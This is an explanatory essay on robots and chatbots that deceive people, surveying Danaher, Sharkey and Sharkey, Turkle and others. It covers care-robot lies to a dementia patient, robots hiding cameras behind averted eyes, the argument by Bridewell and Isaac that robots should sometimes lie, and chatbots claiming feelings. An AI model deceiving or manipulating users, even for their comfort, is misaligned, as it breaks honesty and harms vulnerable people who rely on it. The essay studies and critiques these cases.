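# Deception by robots: false claims about the world, apparent feelings and hidden capacities

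## What it means for a robot to deceive

Roughly, a robot deceives when its words, looks or movements give someone a false or misleading impression, though philosophers disagree about how to make this definition more precise. The disagreement matters most for social robots, which are physical machines built to interact with people through speech, gesture or expression. Designers of these robots rely on anthropomorphism, psychologists' term for people's tendency to attribute human characteristics to such machines.

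Three cases illustrate what deception by a robot might look like. A care robot looks after Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease. She asks when her husband will be home, and the robot tells her he will be home soon, although it has information that he died about three years ago. In a home goods store, a robot helping a worker called Anita carry a couch says that it will be really sore tomorrow. The robot cannot feel anything, but Anita is worried, so she tells it to stop and finds someone else to help. In a private house, a robot turns its eyes away from the person in front of it while a hidden camera keeps recording.

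Rosero, Dula and colleagues wrote the stories of Maria and Anita for *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), a survey of public attitudes. The robot that looks away comes from *Averting Robot Eyes* (2017), an essay on privacy in the home by Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues. Maria's robot misleads her about her husband, Anita's robot misleads her about its own body, and the robot in the house misleads people about what it is doing at that moment. Whether all three count as deception, and deserve the same blame, depends on how we define deception.

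### A signal, an expectation and a further purpose

In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), the philosopher John Danaher sets three conditions for a robot to deceive. The robot must use a signal, which can be an utterance or a humanlike cue such as a glance. Its use of the signal must violate the expectations people normally have of such signals, most commonly because the signal is false or misleading. The violation must also serve an ulterior purpose, either the robot's own or that of somebody behind it.

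Much of this section draws on a 2017 book chapter by Will Bridewell, a computer scientist, and Alistair Isaac, a philosopher, in which they argue that robots need to be able to deceive. They start from the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that conversation depends on a shared expectation that speakers will be truthful, say as much as the listener needs, keep to the point and be clear. Bridewell and Isaac call expectations like these standing norms. Politeness is another, and it can conflict with truthfulness. If a friend shows you a poem you don't think much of, you might say "you must have put a lot of work into it". This avoids giving your opinion but stays within the ordinary rules of talk between friends.

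On Bridewell and Isaac's view, deception begins when a goal from outside these norms outranks them. Their paper *Reasoning About Deceit* gives the example of a used-car salesman who says that the wheels are in great condition. If he thinks the wheels are bad, he is lying. If he has no idea and doesn't care, he is bullshitting, a technical term in philosophy for speaking without regard to the truth. If the wheels are fine and he mentions them to draw attention away from the car's other faults, he is paltering. He is being deceptive in all three cases because he ranks selling the car above being honest with the customer.

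Danaher keeps the norms and the ulterior end in his definition, but he thinks a theory of speech leaves out too much. The robot with the camera, for example, deceives without speaking. People take turned-away eyes as a sign that someone has stopped watching, and a robot that looks away while filming exploits that expectation, just as the salesman exploits his customer's. Danaher allows that the idea of a speech act might be stretched to cover body language, but he prefers to include looks and behaviour in the definition. His definition therefore covers what other writers call dishonest anthropomorphism, the use of humanlike looks or behaviour to give people a false idea of what a robot is or does.

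Danaher thinks a robot can have an ulterior end, since even a simple algorithm works towards some output. The harder question is whose end it is. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after Edmond Rostand's play, in which Cyrano writes love letters that the handsome Christian sends to Roxane as his own. A highly autonomous robot might develop deceptive goals of its own, but in many cases the goals will be those of a designer or manufacturer.

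The requirement of an ulterior end is easier to meet than it looks, because nearly every feature of a commercial robot serves someone's further purpose, even if only to sell the robot. The requirement is therefore good at excluding accidents but does little to separate sinister designs from ordinary ones. Danaher himself says that some ulterior ends are benign or even beneficial.

He sorts deception first by what the signal is about. If it concerns the world outside the robot, as in Maria's case, he calls it external state deception. The other two types concern the robot itself. In superficial state deception, the robot signals a capacity or inner state that it lacks, as the sore robot in the store does. In hidden state deception, the robot conceals a capacity or state that it has, as the robot with the camera does.

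Critics tend to conflate superficial state deception, in which a robot appears to have a feeling or capacity it lacks, with hidden state deception, in which it conceals a capacity it has. Danaher uses the example of a robot's eyes to show why the two should be kept separate. A robot whose eyes are working cameras may look away from you while filming you with another, hidden camera, so it conceals a capacity without faking one. Another robot may seem to look straight at you but be unable to see. Danaher argues that superficial state deception is usually not deception at all, because a robot's consistent behaviour is enough evidence for how we ought to treat it, but that hidden state deception can amount to betrayal.

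### Does anyone have to intend it?

In *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception* (2017), the philosophers Tom Sorell and Heather Draper comment on a set of British principles for robotics. One principle is that designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users. According to their critics Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey, in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2021), Sorell and Draper hold that deception requires "the intentional creation of false beliefs", specifically the false belief that the robot is a real human or animal. Few robots would ever count as deceptive under that definition.

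The requirement that deception be intentional is an old one. The philosopher Thomas Carson defines deception, roughly, as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. Sissela Bok, in her book on lying, holds that a lie is always intentional, but that a person who passes on a falsehood in good faith, because she is misinformed, tired or deluded, may deceive her listener without lying to him. Sharkey and Sharkey side with Bok and recommend considering deception from the position of the person deceived. On their view, someone who believes that a robot cares about her is deceived, even if nobody intended it.

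They offer evidence from biology and from dementia care. The dark form of the peppered moth is hard for predators to see in polluted areas, and the viceroy butterfly, which they describe as palatable, has the markings of the monarch, which birds avoid. Neither insect intends to deceive. In dementia care, carers use ordinary baby dolls to prompt memories and conversation. Manufacturers made these dolls as toys for children, yet many patients come to believe that the doll is a real baby. They try to feed it, and some are willing to give up their own bed so that it can sleep well.

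The animals do show that deception can occur without intention. But biologists who drop the intention requirement put something in its place, and Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, explain why they must. Any theory of deception needs a principled way to tell deceptive signals from signals that merely happen to mislead. Intention used to do that job. In the animal literature the sender's benefit does it instead: a signal is deceptive if the sender sends it, it misleads the receiver, and the sender benefits from misleading the receiver. Natural selection then favours the signal, so the receiver's mistake is no accident. (Mimicry is awkward even so. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis point out that a bird that sees the markings learns, correctly, that it has met either the real thing or a mimic, and they revise the theory of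 what signals mean in order to explain how the bird is misled.)

The butterfly passes this test, but the doll seems not to, because no toymaker gains from a patient's belief that her doll is a baby. Sharkey and Sharkey quote a definition of animal deception, by the psychologists Charles Bond and Michael Robinson, as false communication that tends to benefit the communicator, but they don't ask who the communicator is in the case of the dolls or what it gains. Their conclusion may still be right for robots. If care homes buy the robot pets that residents respond to most warmly, and residents respond most warmly to the ones they take to be alive, then the market will favour misleading designs much as predators favour dark moths, even if nobody intends to create a false belief. Sharkey and Sharkey don't make this argument, which depends on benefit to the sender.

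Danaher's definition is closer to the biologists'. He also drops conscious intention, and for a good reason. Robots allegedly mislead us about whether they have intentions, among other things, so a definition that presupposes intentions would prejudge that question. He still requires an ulterior end, which excludes accidents roughly as sender benefit does for moths. Oddly, his three conditions don't require anyone to end up with a false belief. A robot that looks away while filming a person who knows about the camera might still qualify. Sharkey and Sharkey treat the false belief as most important.

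What it means for a robot to deceive remains an open question. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, count humanlike design as deception, "intentional or unintentional", once it extends to claims of humanlikeness, agency and selfhood. A few pages later they define deception as a deliberate act, which contradicts this. The mistake is easy to make because "deception" can mean either deceiving someone or being deceived.

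### The seal, the doll and the averted eyes

Applying all three accounts to the same cases shows where they differ. Paro is a therapeutic robot shaped like a baby harp seal, meant for older people and especially those with dementia. Sharkey and Wood explain in *The Paro seal robot* that its sweet face, seal's cry and reactions to being stroked or hit invite people to nurture it.

| Case | Sorell and Draper | Sharkey and Sharkey | Danaher |
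|---|---|---|---|
| Paro | No deception | Deception of anyone who takes it to feel or think | Usually no deception |
| Therapy doll | None by the toymaker | Deception | None by the toymaker |
| Averted eyes | Deception if deliberate, on the intention test alone | Deception if the person believes that nothing is recording | Deception if the looking away serves a further purpose |

Sorell and Draper find no deception in Paro. Its makers wanted to remind people of a pet and relieve their stress, not to convince anyone that the robot was a seal, and it can comfort people who know that it isn't one. Sharkey and Sharkey agree about the makers' intentions but consider them irrelevant, because the robot creates an illusion of sentience for some users, and those users are deceived. Danaher doesn't discuss Paro, but his conditions fairly clearly imply that it is deceptive only if the rest of its behaviour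 contradicts its cry. The cry is a signal, and comforting the user is arguably an ulterior end, but the condition about expectations is not met, since he holds that a cue does not violate them merely because it comes from a robot.

The doll isn't a robot, so Danaher's definition applies to it only by analogy. Even then, the toymaker has no ulterior purpose that the patient's mistake could serve. But if a carer gives the patient the doll so that the patient will take it for a baby and calm down, the carer has both an intention to cause the mistake and a further purpose, so all three accounts can identify a deceiver. The accounts disagree about the doll only when we consider only the toymaker.

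Danaher and Sharkey and Sharkey will normally agree about the robot that averts its eyes. Sorell and Draper are harder to place. A designer who makes the robot look away so that people will think it has stopped watching is creating a false belief on purpose. But nobody in the house takes the robot for a human or an animal, and if that is the only false belief that counts, the most sinister of the three designs isn't deceptive. That seems a good reason to count other false beliefs too, whether or not deception requires intention.

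The other two accounts disagree about a variation of this case. One team of engineers gives the robot a shifting gaze because a fixed stare unsettles people, and another adds a camera that must run constantly for the robot to navigate. Nobody considers how the two features will work together. The owner assumes that the robot isn't filming when it looks away. According to Sharkey and Sharkey, she is deceived. On Danaher's definition, she has made an understandable mistake, because her false belief serves no one's purpose. Danaher better describes what the engineers did, but her false belief is what matters when deciding whether the robot should go on sale.

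### False claims about the world

External state deception looks the simplest of Danaher's types, and he gives it little space. His example is a medical robot that misleads you about your health to tempt you into treatment you don't need. He says this would be very bad but not philosophically new. If it would be wrong for a human to deceive someone about a given fact, he thinks it is wrong for a robot too, and he sees no reason to apply a different standard to robots where a human would be right to deceive. In experiments by Bertram Malle and colleagues, people judged robots more by the consequences of their actions than they judged humans. Danaher replies that what people expect of robots doesn't settle what they ought to expect. He leaves open who is responsible for the deception, since someone other than the robot may have chosen its purpose.

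Maria's robot is a fair test of Danaher's view that we should judge a robot's answer as we would judge the same answer from a human carer. On this view, if a kind nurse may tell Maria that Steven will be home soon, the robot may too. The story is designed to make this lie tempting, because the truth may bring back painful memories, Maria will probably ask again if the robot ignores her, and nobody can call her doctor every time.

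One objection is that people don't take a robot's claims the way they take a nurse's. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on social robots and informed consent, suggests that people may assume a robot is drawing on the internet and so think it less likely to be wrong than a person relying on memory. The same falsehood would then do more damage coming from a robot. The objection is serious, but Danaher can answer most of it. Doctors are already held to stricter rules than neighbours because patients rely on them. If people rely on robots as they do on experts, the rules for experts apply to robots too.

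Bridewell and Isaac go further and argue that robots should sometimes deceive. In a 2017 interview with Gizmodo, Isaac used the example of a murderer who demands to know where his intended victim is. A robot that cannot lie can at best keep silent, while one that can lie could send the murderer the wrong way. Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, might therefore require a lie. Isaac also said that the trouble with HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that has to hide the mission's real purpose from its crew and ends up killing them, was that nobody had programmed it how to lie.

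The murderer example shows that truthfulness isn't an absolute duty, but most people already believe that, and we learn little from it about ordinary days in a care home. For everyday cases, Bridewell and Isaac rely on white lies, such as praise for a colleague's haircut or polite interest in a team one doesn't follow. These help people get along, and robots that work among people will need the same skill. But on their own strict account, a polite compliment isn't deception proper, because it puts one standing norm above another without any ulterior motive. A good part of the case for deceptive robots is therefore a case for polite ones, though in the interview Isaac uses "deception" more loosely, for any act meant to misdirect or to induce a false belief.

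Isaac also told Gizmodo that robots that lie in these friendly ways will come to seem more like us, and that this is good if we want to work closely with them. Sharkey and Sharkey fear the same effect, because people may trust a machine to do work it cannot do if it seems to understand them. Bridewell answered such worries by saying that nobody is forced to believe a robot, and that we weigh its statements by source and context, as we do a salesperson's. That is reasonable for a car buyer, but it doesn't help Maria.

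People's views on whether a robot may deceive seem to depend on the stakes. In *What Should a Robot Do?*, Rogers, Webber and colleagues (2024) gave scenarios to 82 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. When the robot was helping an older adult sort pills, 74 percent gave explanations that stressed truthfulness, and 70 percent did when it was teaching a child to swim. When the robot was playing a game with an older adult, 39 percent thought lying or losing on purpose was always fine, and another 32 percent said it depended on the situation. When it was playing with a child who had just made a poor move, 54 percent opposed losing on purpose if the child was calm, and 52 percent if the child was frustrated. Most of us would probably say much the same about a babysitter, which fits Danaher's view, but the survey asked only about robots,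 so it cannot show that people judge robots and humans by the same standard.

*The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (Kim, El-Helou and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a robot harmlessly tricks people face to face. The robot imitates street vendors who offer a cone, whisk it away as the customer reaches for it, and eventually hand it over. The researchers fitted a robot arm with a 55-centimetre rod, attached a mock ice cream cone to the tip with magnets, and tracked the participant's hand so that the arm could dodge it. The robot had five tricks, including bouncing the cone sideways and swinging it away in a large arc.

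The researchers recruited 91 people and analysed data from 90. Every participant received the cone once in a plain handover and once after the tricks, in random order. Nobody warned them about any deception. The researchers also randomly assigned each participant to a short, medium or long version of the routine. The long version lasted four times as long as the short one.

People rated the deceptive, teasing handover as more pleasurable and engaging, and the robot as slightly more competent. They also trusted the robot less, finding it less reliable, transparent, benevolent and ethical, and they felt less safe. Most of these effects were large. Partial eta squared, a measure of effect size for which 0.14 already counts as large, was 0.45 for pleasure and 0.50 for both reliability and perceived safety, but only 0.06 for competence. The length of the routine made no significant difference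 to any of the ratings, and people who managed to grab the cone felt no safer than those who failed.

Kim and colleagues also asked what participants would pay for an ice cream served this way. Overall, the tricks made no difference to the price. People in the long group offered $9.87 after the tricks and $4.59 after the plain handover, but the short group offered $8.06 for the same plain handover. The prices are therefore too noisy to support much of a conclusion.

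The drop in trust is the more interesting finding, but the design leaves its cause uncertain. The plain handover involved no dodging, so participants who felt less safe after the tricks may have minded being misled, or may simply have minded a long rod swinging near their hands. A comparison with equally lively movements that misled nobody would have helped to separate the two. The study also relied on questionnaires after a single laboratory encounter, so it does not show whether the lost trust would return once people knew the tricks were a joke.

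The trick is only partly external state deception. A feint with a cone misleads you about where the cone is going, but just as much about what the robot means to do, which Danaher would class as a fact about the robot. At an ice cream stall, the teasing is part of the show, and a customer who knows the routine has little ground for complaint. But the participants in the laboratory had been told only to expect a handover.

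## Robots that appear to have feelings they may lack

Nobody can check whether a robot is sad in the way a carer can check whether Maria's husband is alive. In *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*, the psychologist Sherry Turkle (2007) describes Ruth, a 72-year-old woman in a nursing home study who was depressed because her son had broken off contact with her. Ruth came to think that Paro, the robot seal, was just as depressed. She stroked it, told it that she knew it was sad and that things were hard, and comforted herself by comforting it. Turkle asks what we should make of comfort that rests on an illusion of being understood.

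### Turkle's objection

Turkle says that Paro understands nothing and cares nothing for the person stroking it. We respond to it because eye contact, friendly gestures and attention to our movements push what she calls our "Darwinian buttons". Humans evolved without having to tell real relationships from simulated ones, so we react to these signals as if somebody were there. We start to look after the machine and then want it to care about us in return. Turkle thinks this hope is pure fantasy, whereas a person who lets us down could at least have cared. She sums up an older attitude to computers as "simulated feeling is not feeling, and simulated love is never love", and regrets its decline.

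Learning how a robot works doesn't seem to stop people from responding to it as if it had feelings. In 2001 Turkle and her colleagues introduced thirty children, aged 5 to 13, to Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. One of Cog's arms was broken, and the children tried to make it comfortable and wanted to sing and dance to cheer it up. Cog's main developer, Brian Scassellati, then spent about half an hour showing each child how the robot tracked eyes, followed movement and imitated people. He made it plain that Cog was running a long list of instructions, which scrolled down a screen. Within minutes the children were competing for its attention again.

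Turkle also discussed robot carers with Richard, a former colleague left severely disabled by a car accident. One aide at his rehabilitation centre had pulled him by the hair, and another had dragged him by his tubes. Richard told her that a robot would never do that, but he still preferred the sadistic aide who had dragged him, because that person "had a story" and he could find out about it.

The strongest form of the objection is that a robot that acts as if it cares offers a mutual relationship when only the person cares. That offer is false even if the person enjoys the relationship and could explain how the machine works.

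### Danaher's answer

Danaher thinks simulated feeling can be genuine feeling, at least for the purpose of deciding how to treat robots.

1. We cannot observe anyone else's feelings, so behaviour is the best evidence we have of them.
2. Other evidence, such as what a creature is made of or whether it has a brain, doesn't override behaviour that is complete and consistent.
3. So if a robot's behaviour completely and consistently suggests affection, we are entitled to treat the affection as genuine.
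4. So a robot's show of affection is not deceptive merely because a robot makes it.

He calls the underlying theory ethical behaviourism. He illustrates the first premise with his own relationship. He knows that he loves his partner because he feels it, but she can judge only by his behaviour, and she would be right to doubt him if it didn't match what he professed.

For the second premise, Danaher compares a whimpering dog with a whimpering robot. If the robot's behaviour consistently suggests that its whimper is genuine, he thinks only an unjustified loyalty to biology could lead us to take the dog seriously and ignore the robot. As for brains, some people with hydrocephalus lack much of the usual brain tissue yet behave much like anyone else, and nobody dismisses their feelings. Danaher asks us to imagine such a person with no brain tissue at all. This may be impossible, but he finds it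 hard to see why we would stop taking her feelings seriously. He adds that when in doubt, we should include too many beings in our moral concern rather than too few.

Painted eyes on a robot don't show that it can see you. The evidence becomes more "complete" if its gaze follows you around the room, if it can describe how you look, and if it can talk about the colours you are wearing. The evidence is "consistent" if the robot's behaviour fits together. A robot that is affectionate on some days and acts against your interests on others may be a false friend, but its other behaviour reveals this. On his view, a robot that shows some affection but never does the rest of what friends do has an incomplete affection rather than a fake one.

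Danaher's thesis is about evidence. He doesn't say that feelings are nothing more than behaviour, as some earlier behaviourists did, and he takes no view on what minds are made of.

That modesty weakens his last step. Superficial state deception occurs only if the robot lacks the state it signals, and his theory doesn't settle whether it does. If a robot with flawless behaviour feels nothing, the people who believe in its affection are justified but wrong. His premises would show that nobody is entitled to accuse it of deception just because it is a robot, but they would not show that there is no deception.

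The argument also defends Paro less well than it seems to. Nothing Turkle reports suggests that Paro could pass checks about Ruth's son like those for the painted eyes. Danaher could reply that Ruth jumped to a conclusion and that Paro's sympathy is merely incomplete, but painted eyes are incomplete too, and he agrees that they can mislead.

### What explains the behaviour

Danaher first defended ethical behaviourism in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* as a way to decide which robots have moral status, meaning that we are not free to treat them however we like. Most of his critics attack that version, but their arguments also apply to deception, because both questions depend on whether the robot has the states it appears to have.

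The philosopher Jilles Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, asks us to imagine a robot dog that behaves just like a real one but is visibly a robot. Somebody kicks it, and it screams and runs away. It might scream because it feels pain, or because its designers built it to scream when kicked. For a real dog, pain is the best explanation, partly because dogs share our ancestry and have nervous systems similar to ours. For the robot, Smids thinks the second explanation is far better, because nobody knows how to build a machine that feels pain, and adding pain would complicate the design without making the robot work better.

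Smids argues more broadly that we judge whether something has a mind by looking for the best explanation of its behaviour, not by matching one set of behaviour against another. He imagines a second robot, with the same processing capacities as the robot dog, that looks for food like a hamster, roars like a lion when someone hits it, and wags its tail at kind words. It behaves like no animal we know, but if the robot dog can feel, so can this one. And if we are looking for the best explanation, he argues, we have no reason to ignore what we know about how a robot was made.

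One could reply that his two explanations could both be true. Maybe the only way to build a machine that behaves exactly as if it were in pain is to build one that is in pain. Smids considers this reply for self-awareness and grants that it might be correct, but he doubts it, because quite simple social cues lead people to attribute minds to machines. He seems clearly right about the robots we have now, which makes Danaher's second premise doubtful.

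The philosopher Sven Nyholm makes a different objection in his book *Humans and Robots*. Musiał (2023), in *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception*, summarises it as a distinction between reasons to believe and reasons to value. A friend's behaviour gives us reason to believe that she is our friend, but we value the goodwill behind it. So two people could behave identically and we might still reasonably value only one as a friend. Nyholm doesn't deny that robots have some kind of inner life. He calls it "robotic in nature", in a passage quoted in a *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of the book, and warns against confusing it with that of a human or an animal.

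In *What Matters for Moral Status* (2021), Danaher made concessions to both critics. He conceded to Smids that he can't be strictly neutral about which inner property matters, because pain behaviour is relevant only if we already think that the capacity to feel matters. He also accepted that people can argue from behaviour to its best explanation as well as by comparison. He replied to Nyholm that an ethical behaviourist can agree that what a robot feels is what ultimately counts. Musiał considers this a real change because Danaher had earlier written that what goes on inside doesn't matter ethically. But Danaher still holds that behaviour is sufficient evidence, and that other kinds of evidence are too unreliable to defeat it.

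In that paper, Danaher mainly argues against Henry Shevlin, whose *How Could We Know When a Robot was a Moral Patient?* (2021) proposed looking for similar cognition as well as similar behaviour. Danaher discusses three of Shevlin's worries.

One objection is that we cannot use a behavioural test to judge a being that acts like no human or animal. Danaher replies that this is a flaw only if we have other good evidence that the being has a mind, which is what is in dispute.

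Another objection is that a crafty engineer could build a machine to pass the test and do little else. Danaher admits the danger but says every test has it. People can beat a lie detector by controlling their breathing and clenching their muscles, and a brain scan by controlling their attention. The best we can do is insist on many kinds of evidence. This is a fair reply, but a suspect in a lie detector test didn't design his own nervous system, whereas the maker of a robot chooses both what it does and how it works, and can often tell us which behaviours are there for show.

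Shevlin also imagines a sea slug that has no central nervous system but seems to react to pain through mechanisms in its skin. Most of us would hesitate to say that it suffers. Danaher thinks this hesitation begs the question, and that we can't separate cognition from behaviour anyway. Scientists learned what different parts of the brain do by watching how people with damage to those parts behaved, so evidence about the brain ultimately rests on behaviour. But he admits he finds it puzzling that we also need assumptions about minds to make sense of behaviour. He suspects that each of us began by connecting our own experience with our own behaviour. If so, inferring minds from behaviour is most reliable for creatures built like us, which supports Smids's position more than Danaher's.

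### Three versions of a love affair

Musiał, the critic who deals directly with deception, argues that we could never work out from behaviour alone whether a robot was faking a feeling. He gives an example about people, in three versions. In the first, B does everything that their culture counts as loving A, and lie detectors and brain scans confirm that B is sincere. But B doesn't want to get married, so A decides that the love is a sham. In the second, B marries A and afterwards behaves much less lovingly, yet A is sure that the love is real. In the third, B refuses to marry, A leaves, and B treats a new partner, C, exactly as B had treated A, but C has no doubts about B's love.

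In the first two versions, A's understanding of marriage makes one act outweigh everything else B does. In the first and third, B behaves the same way, but the partners reach opposite verdicts. Musiał concludes that behaviour isn't complete or consistent in itself. Someone has to decide which behaviour matters and what would explain it.

Musiał anticipates the objection that A is just being unreasonable in the first version, especially after the brain scans. He replies that even if only one verdict is correct, it is correct because of a good interpretation of the behaviour, which the behaviour alone doesn't supply. I think he is right, and this is a particular problem for the word "complete". A robot's affection might be complete by the standard of a pet rabbit but far from complete by the standard of a husband, and we can't learn which standard to use by watching the robot.

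Musiał turns this into a principle in stages. In the version he constructs on Danaher's behalf, if a robot's behaviour is about as complete and consistent as another being's, and we don't think that being is faking, we must either accept the robot's behaviour as genuine or reconsider our view of the other being. Musiał first adds that the best explanations of the two sets of behaviour must also match. He then drops the requirement that the behaviour itself match, because a robot in love might act in ways we have never seen. Finally, he allows all relevant evidence, including the designers' intentions, the robot's construction and the experience of the person who lives with it. We then compare our best interpretation of each case.

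As a result, the principle no longer settles much. Musiał acknowledges that it gives no firm answers and is meant as a framework for different approaches. Turkle and Danaher could both accept it and still disagree about Paro. However, it does rule out treating behaviour as the only evidence.

### Other ways to reject the charge

Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whose 2018 paper Danaher discusses, reject Turkle's objection without treating behaviour as evidence of anything hidden. They see emotions as ways for agents to coordinate what they do, whereas they think critics like Turkle picture an emotion as an inner state that an outward sign either matches or fails to match. On their view, the other party responds to a smile or a cry immediately, without first forming a theory about anyone's mind, so using such cues in robots "does not require any false beliefs". Whether a cue is true or false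 depends on how well it works in the relationship. Danaher agrees with much of this but thinks they go too far, because he wants to say that we can be right or wrong about what a robot feels.

The children who went straight back to playing with Cog fit this account rather well, since they had just seen its program. But a reaction that doesn't need a false belief can still lead to one, as when Ruth, who stroked Paro, came to regard it as depressed.

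In *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh separates three claims that people run together when they call such robots deceptive: that the robots intend to deceive, that their emotions aren't real, and that they pretend to be a kind of thing they are not. He argues that robots as we know them have no intentions, and that their designers usually want people to accept the robots, not to be deceived by them. He also points out that we happily respond to film characters whose feelings are artificial. He suggests that in future we might ask whether a robot's emotional responses are appropriate rather than whether they are authentic, but he advises designers who want people's trust today to avoid giving them reason to call the robots deceptive.

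Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, proposes that we do without the language of deception. He compares robot companions to stage magic, which he thinks the magician and audience perform together. Without spectators there is no show, and without a user there is no robot companion, so designer and user share responsibility for the performance. The machine takes part too, but he doesn't think it can be responsible. He rejects the usual picture, in which the magician knows what is real and the audience sees an illusion, because it makes the audience too passive. On that picture, an honest designer should make sure users know the robot is a trick. Coeckelbergh would instead have us ask whether the performance is good for the people in it, such as older people with limited cognitive abilities who take part in a performance of care.

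This is a sensible question, and a useful reminder that users aren't just dupes. But Coeckelbergh still partly relies on the idea he wants to drop. He says that a failed performance needn't be a problem if everyone knew it was a show, but that it is one if somebody claimed the machine had emotions. Those cases differ in what people have been led to believe. Hornsby, in a thesis on friendship with robots, keeps the distinction. Some users are playing a game of make-believe in which the robot is their friend, and others are deluded, and she argues that we can tell the two apart.

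### Seeing minds without a story

If designers create the impression of a mind, then a plain machine that nobody has dressed up shouldn't produce one. Ciardo, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Are social robots inherently deceptive?*, tested something close to this. They adapted a standard psychological test to see how people understand the behaviour of a robot that was neither social nor humanoid. They told no deceptive story about it and used no complicated interaction. People still readily attributed mental states to it, including false beliefs. (That is, they took the robot to believe something untrue about its situation, which is a fairly sophisticated thing to attribute to a machine.)

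Ciardo and colleagues define deception as a mismatch between people's ordinary picture of a robot and the scientific one. By that definition, nearly any robot might deceive, whatever its makers did. Their study supports Sharkey and Sharkey's view that deception needs no deceiver, but it also weakens the complaint against the designers of social robots in particular, since some of the mismatch would exist without the designers' efforts. The study doesn't measure how much those efforts add.

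The researchers call the study exploratory and its support for their claim provisional. Another reason for caution is that people say a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold without believing that it has thoughts. Edoardo Datteri, one of the researchers, points out in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (2026) that the questionnaires common in this field, which ask people to choose between mental and mechanical descriptions of pictured robots, capture only one aspect of treating something as a thinking agent. In *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots* (2026), Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues propose a platform that keeps a robot's behaviour the same and varies the story people hear about it, which would help to show how much of the effect comes from the story.

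### Chatbots that talk about feelings

Turkle now extends her objection to chatbots. Explaining the title of her new book, *Artificial Intimacy*, she said that "whenever a program says 'I,' it's a deception" (quoted in Cooperman, 2026). She distinguishes this from naming a car, where the owner does all the projecting, because a chatbot behaves in ways that make people feel seen and even loved.

This is too strong as a claim about the word "I", because a navigation app that announces "I have found a faster route" misleads nobody. The interesting cases are programs that say they are lonely or that they missed the user.

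Programs could produce this effect long before they could talk well. Joseph Weizenbaum's Eliza, from the 1960s, only matched and substituted strings of text to turn people's remarks into questions, yet some of his students wanted to be alone with it. Turkle thought at the time that it was no more threatening than a diary, because users could easily see how the program differed from a person. She later wondered whether she had underestimated their attachment to it.

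The gap between appearing to have feelings and having them is much harder to see in a modern language model, and the model's words are weaker evidence of feeling than they look. These models learn from vast amounts of human writing, in which people often describe their feelings, so a model can describe grief or affection fluently whether or not it has any feelings. Its training is therefore always a second possible explanation for these descriptions, just as there was a second explanation for the robot dog's scream. A child cries before she can talk, and her later talk about pain grows out of the crying, but a language model can produce such talk without any earlier behaviour of that kind.

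The same reasoning applies to denials. Developers can train a model to output statements that it feels nothing, whether or not they are true. Such training weakens both claims and denials of feeling as evidence, so a sceptic who relies on a chatbot's denial makes the same mistake as a user who believes its declaration of love.

Danaher could reply that he asks for diverse evidence, and talk is only one kind of behaviour. He could add that many chatbots fail his test of consistency. A model will play a grieving widow for one user and a cheerful salesman for the next, and neither performance is much evidence about the model. But because talk is what language models do best, this defence requires him to give up a good deal of the evidence that talk was meant to provide. When he asked what would show that a robot could see, two of his examples were things it might say.

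Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, which may make Shevlin's proposal to look at cognition seem more promising here. But the proposal faces a more troubling version of Danaher's point about brains. If we call a state inside the model "sadness" because it is active when the model writes sad sentences, we are still relying on the same borrowed words. The state might just as well be the model's representation of a character's sadness. To tell which it is, we would need evidence that doesn't depend on what the model has learned to say.

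Companies that offer chatbots have to decide what the chatbots will say about themselves, and most rules they could choose would favor one side of this dispute. The exception is a rule that a chatbot must admit to being an AI when someone sincerely asks. Turkle and Danaher can both accept this rule, because it corrects a mistake about what the user is talking to without implying anything about whether the chatbot has feelings.

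Makers who require a chatbot to deny having feelings assume, as Turkle does, that we already know it has none. If they let it speak of its feelings as a person would, they assume either that its behaviour is good enough evidence, as Danaher might say of a sufficiently complete and consistent machine, or that such talk is a way of getting along and needs no inner state behind it, as Damiano and Dumouchel would say. If they have it call the question open, they assume that neither its words nor its construction has settled the matter. This third answer seems to me the most accurate for language models, but it isn't neutral, because a lonely person may take it as a hint that the chatbot does have feelings.

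## Robots that hide what they can do

Ruth credited Paro with more than it probably had. People can also credit a robot with too little, and a humanlike body encourages both mistakes. A person can look only one way at a time and can't see in the dark or through walls, so we tend to assume a machine with a face has the same limits. When it turns its head away, it seems to have stopped watching.

Hidden capacities are a concern in an essay by Kaminski and colleagues, which sorts the privacy problems of home robots into data privacy, boundary management and social or relational problems. *Block that metaphor* (Grossman, 2018), a column about a privacy law conference, gives examples. Unlike a phone, which can record you but stays where you put it, a robot can move around and assemble an intimate picture of a household. Boundary management problems arise when people don't know they need to guard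 against a capacity, such as a thermal sensor that works through walls. Social problems arise when designers exploit what we expect of other people to make us reveal more than we would if we understood the situation. One of the essay's remedies is "honest anthropomorphism", which might mean putting the camera in the robot's head so that it points where the eyes point.

Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger built on the essay in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019), which classifies types of dishonest anthropomorphism and the harms they can cause. According to Danaher, they cite psychological studies suggesting that humanlike features make people automatically think of a machine in human terms. Someone who thinks of a robot this way won't be on guard against infrared vision. Leong and Selinger want robots to signal clearly what they are doing and how they differ from people.

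Danaher objects to treating faking capacities and hiding them as one problem, since a robot can do either without the other. The consequences also differ. Someone who wrongly thinks a robot loves her may give it affection it can't return. If she wrongly thinks it isn't watching, she reveals things she meant to keep private.

The distinction is less clear than this suggests. A robot that turns its eyes away also appears to direct its attention elsewhere when it doesn't, so the same glance could count as superficial state deception. Almost any hidden capacity can be redescribed this way, because hiding an ability means appearing to have a limit. The distinction still matters because an engineer can find a camera and trace where its pictures go, but nobody knows how to check in a similar way whether a robot lacks a feeling.

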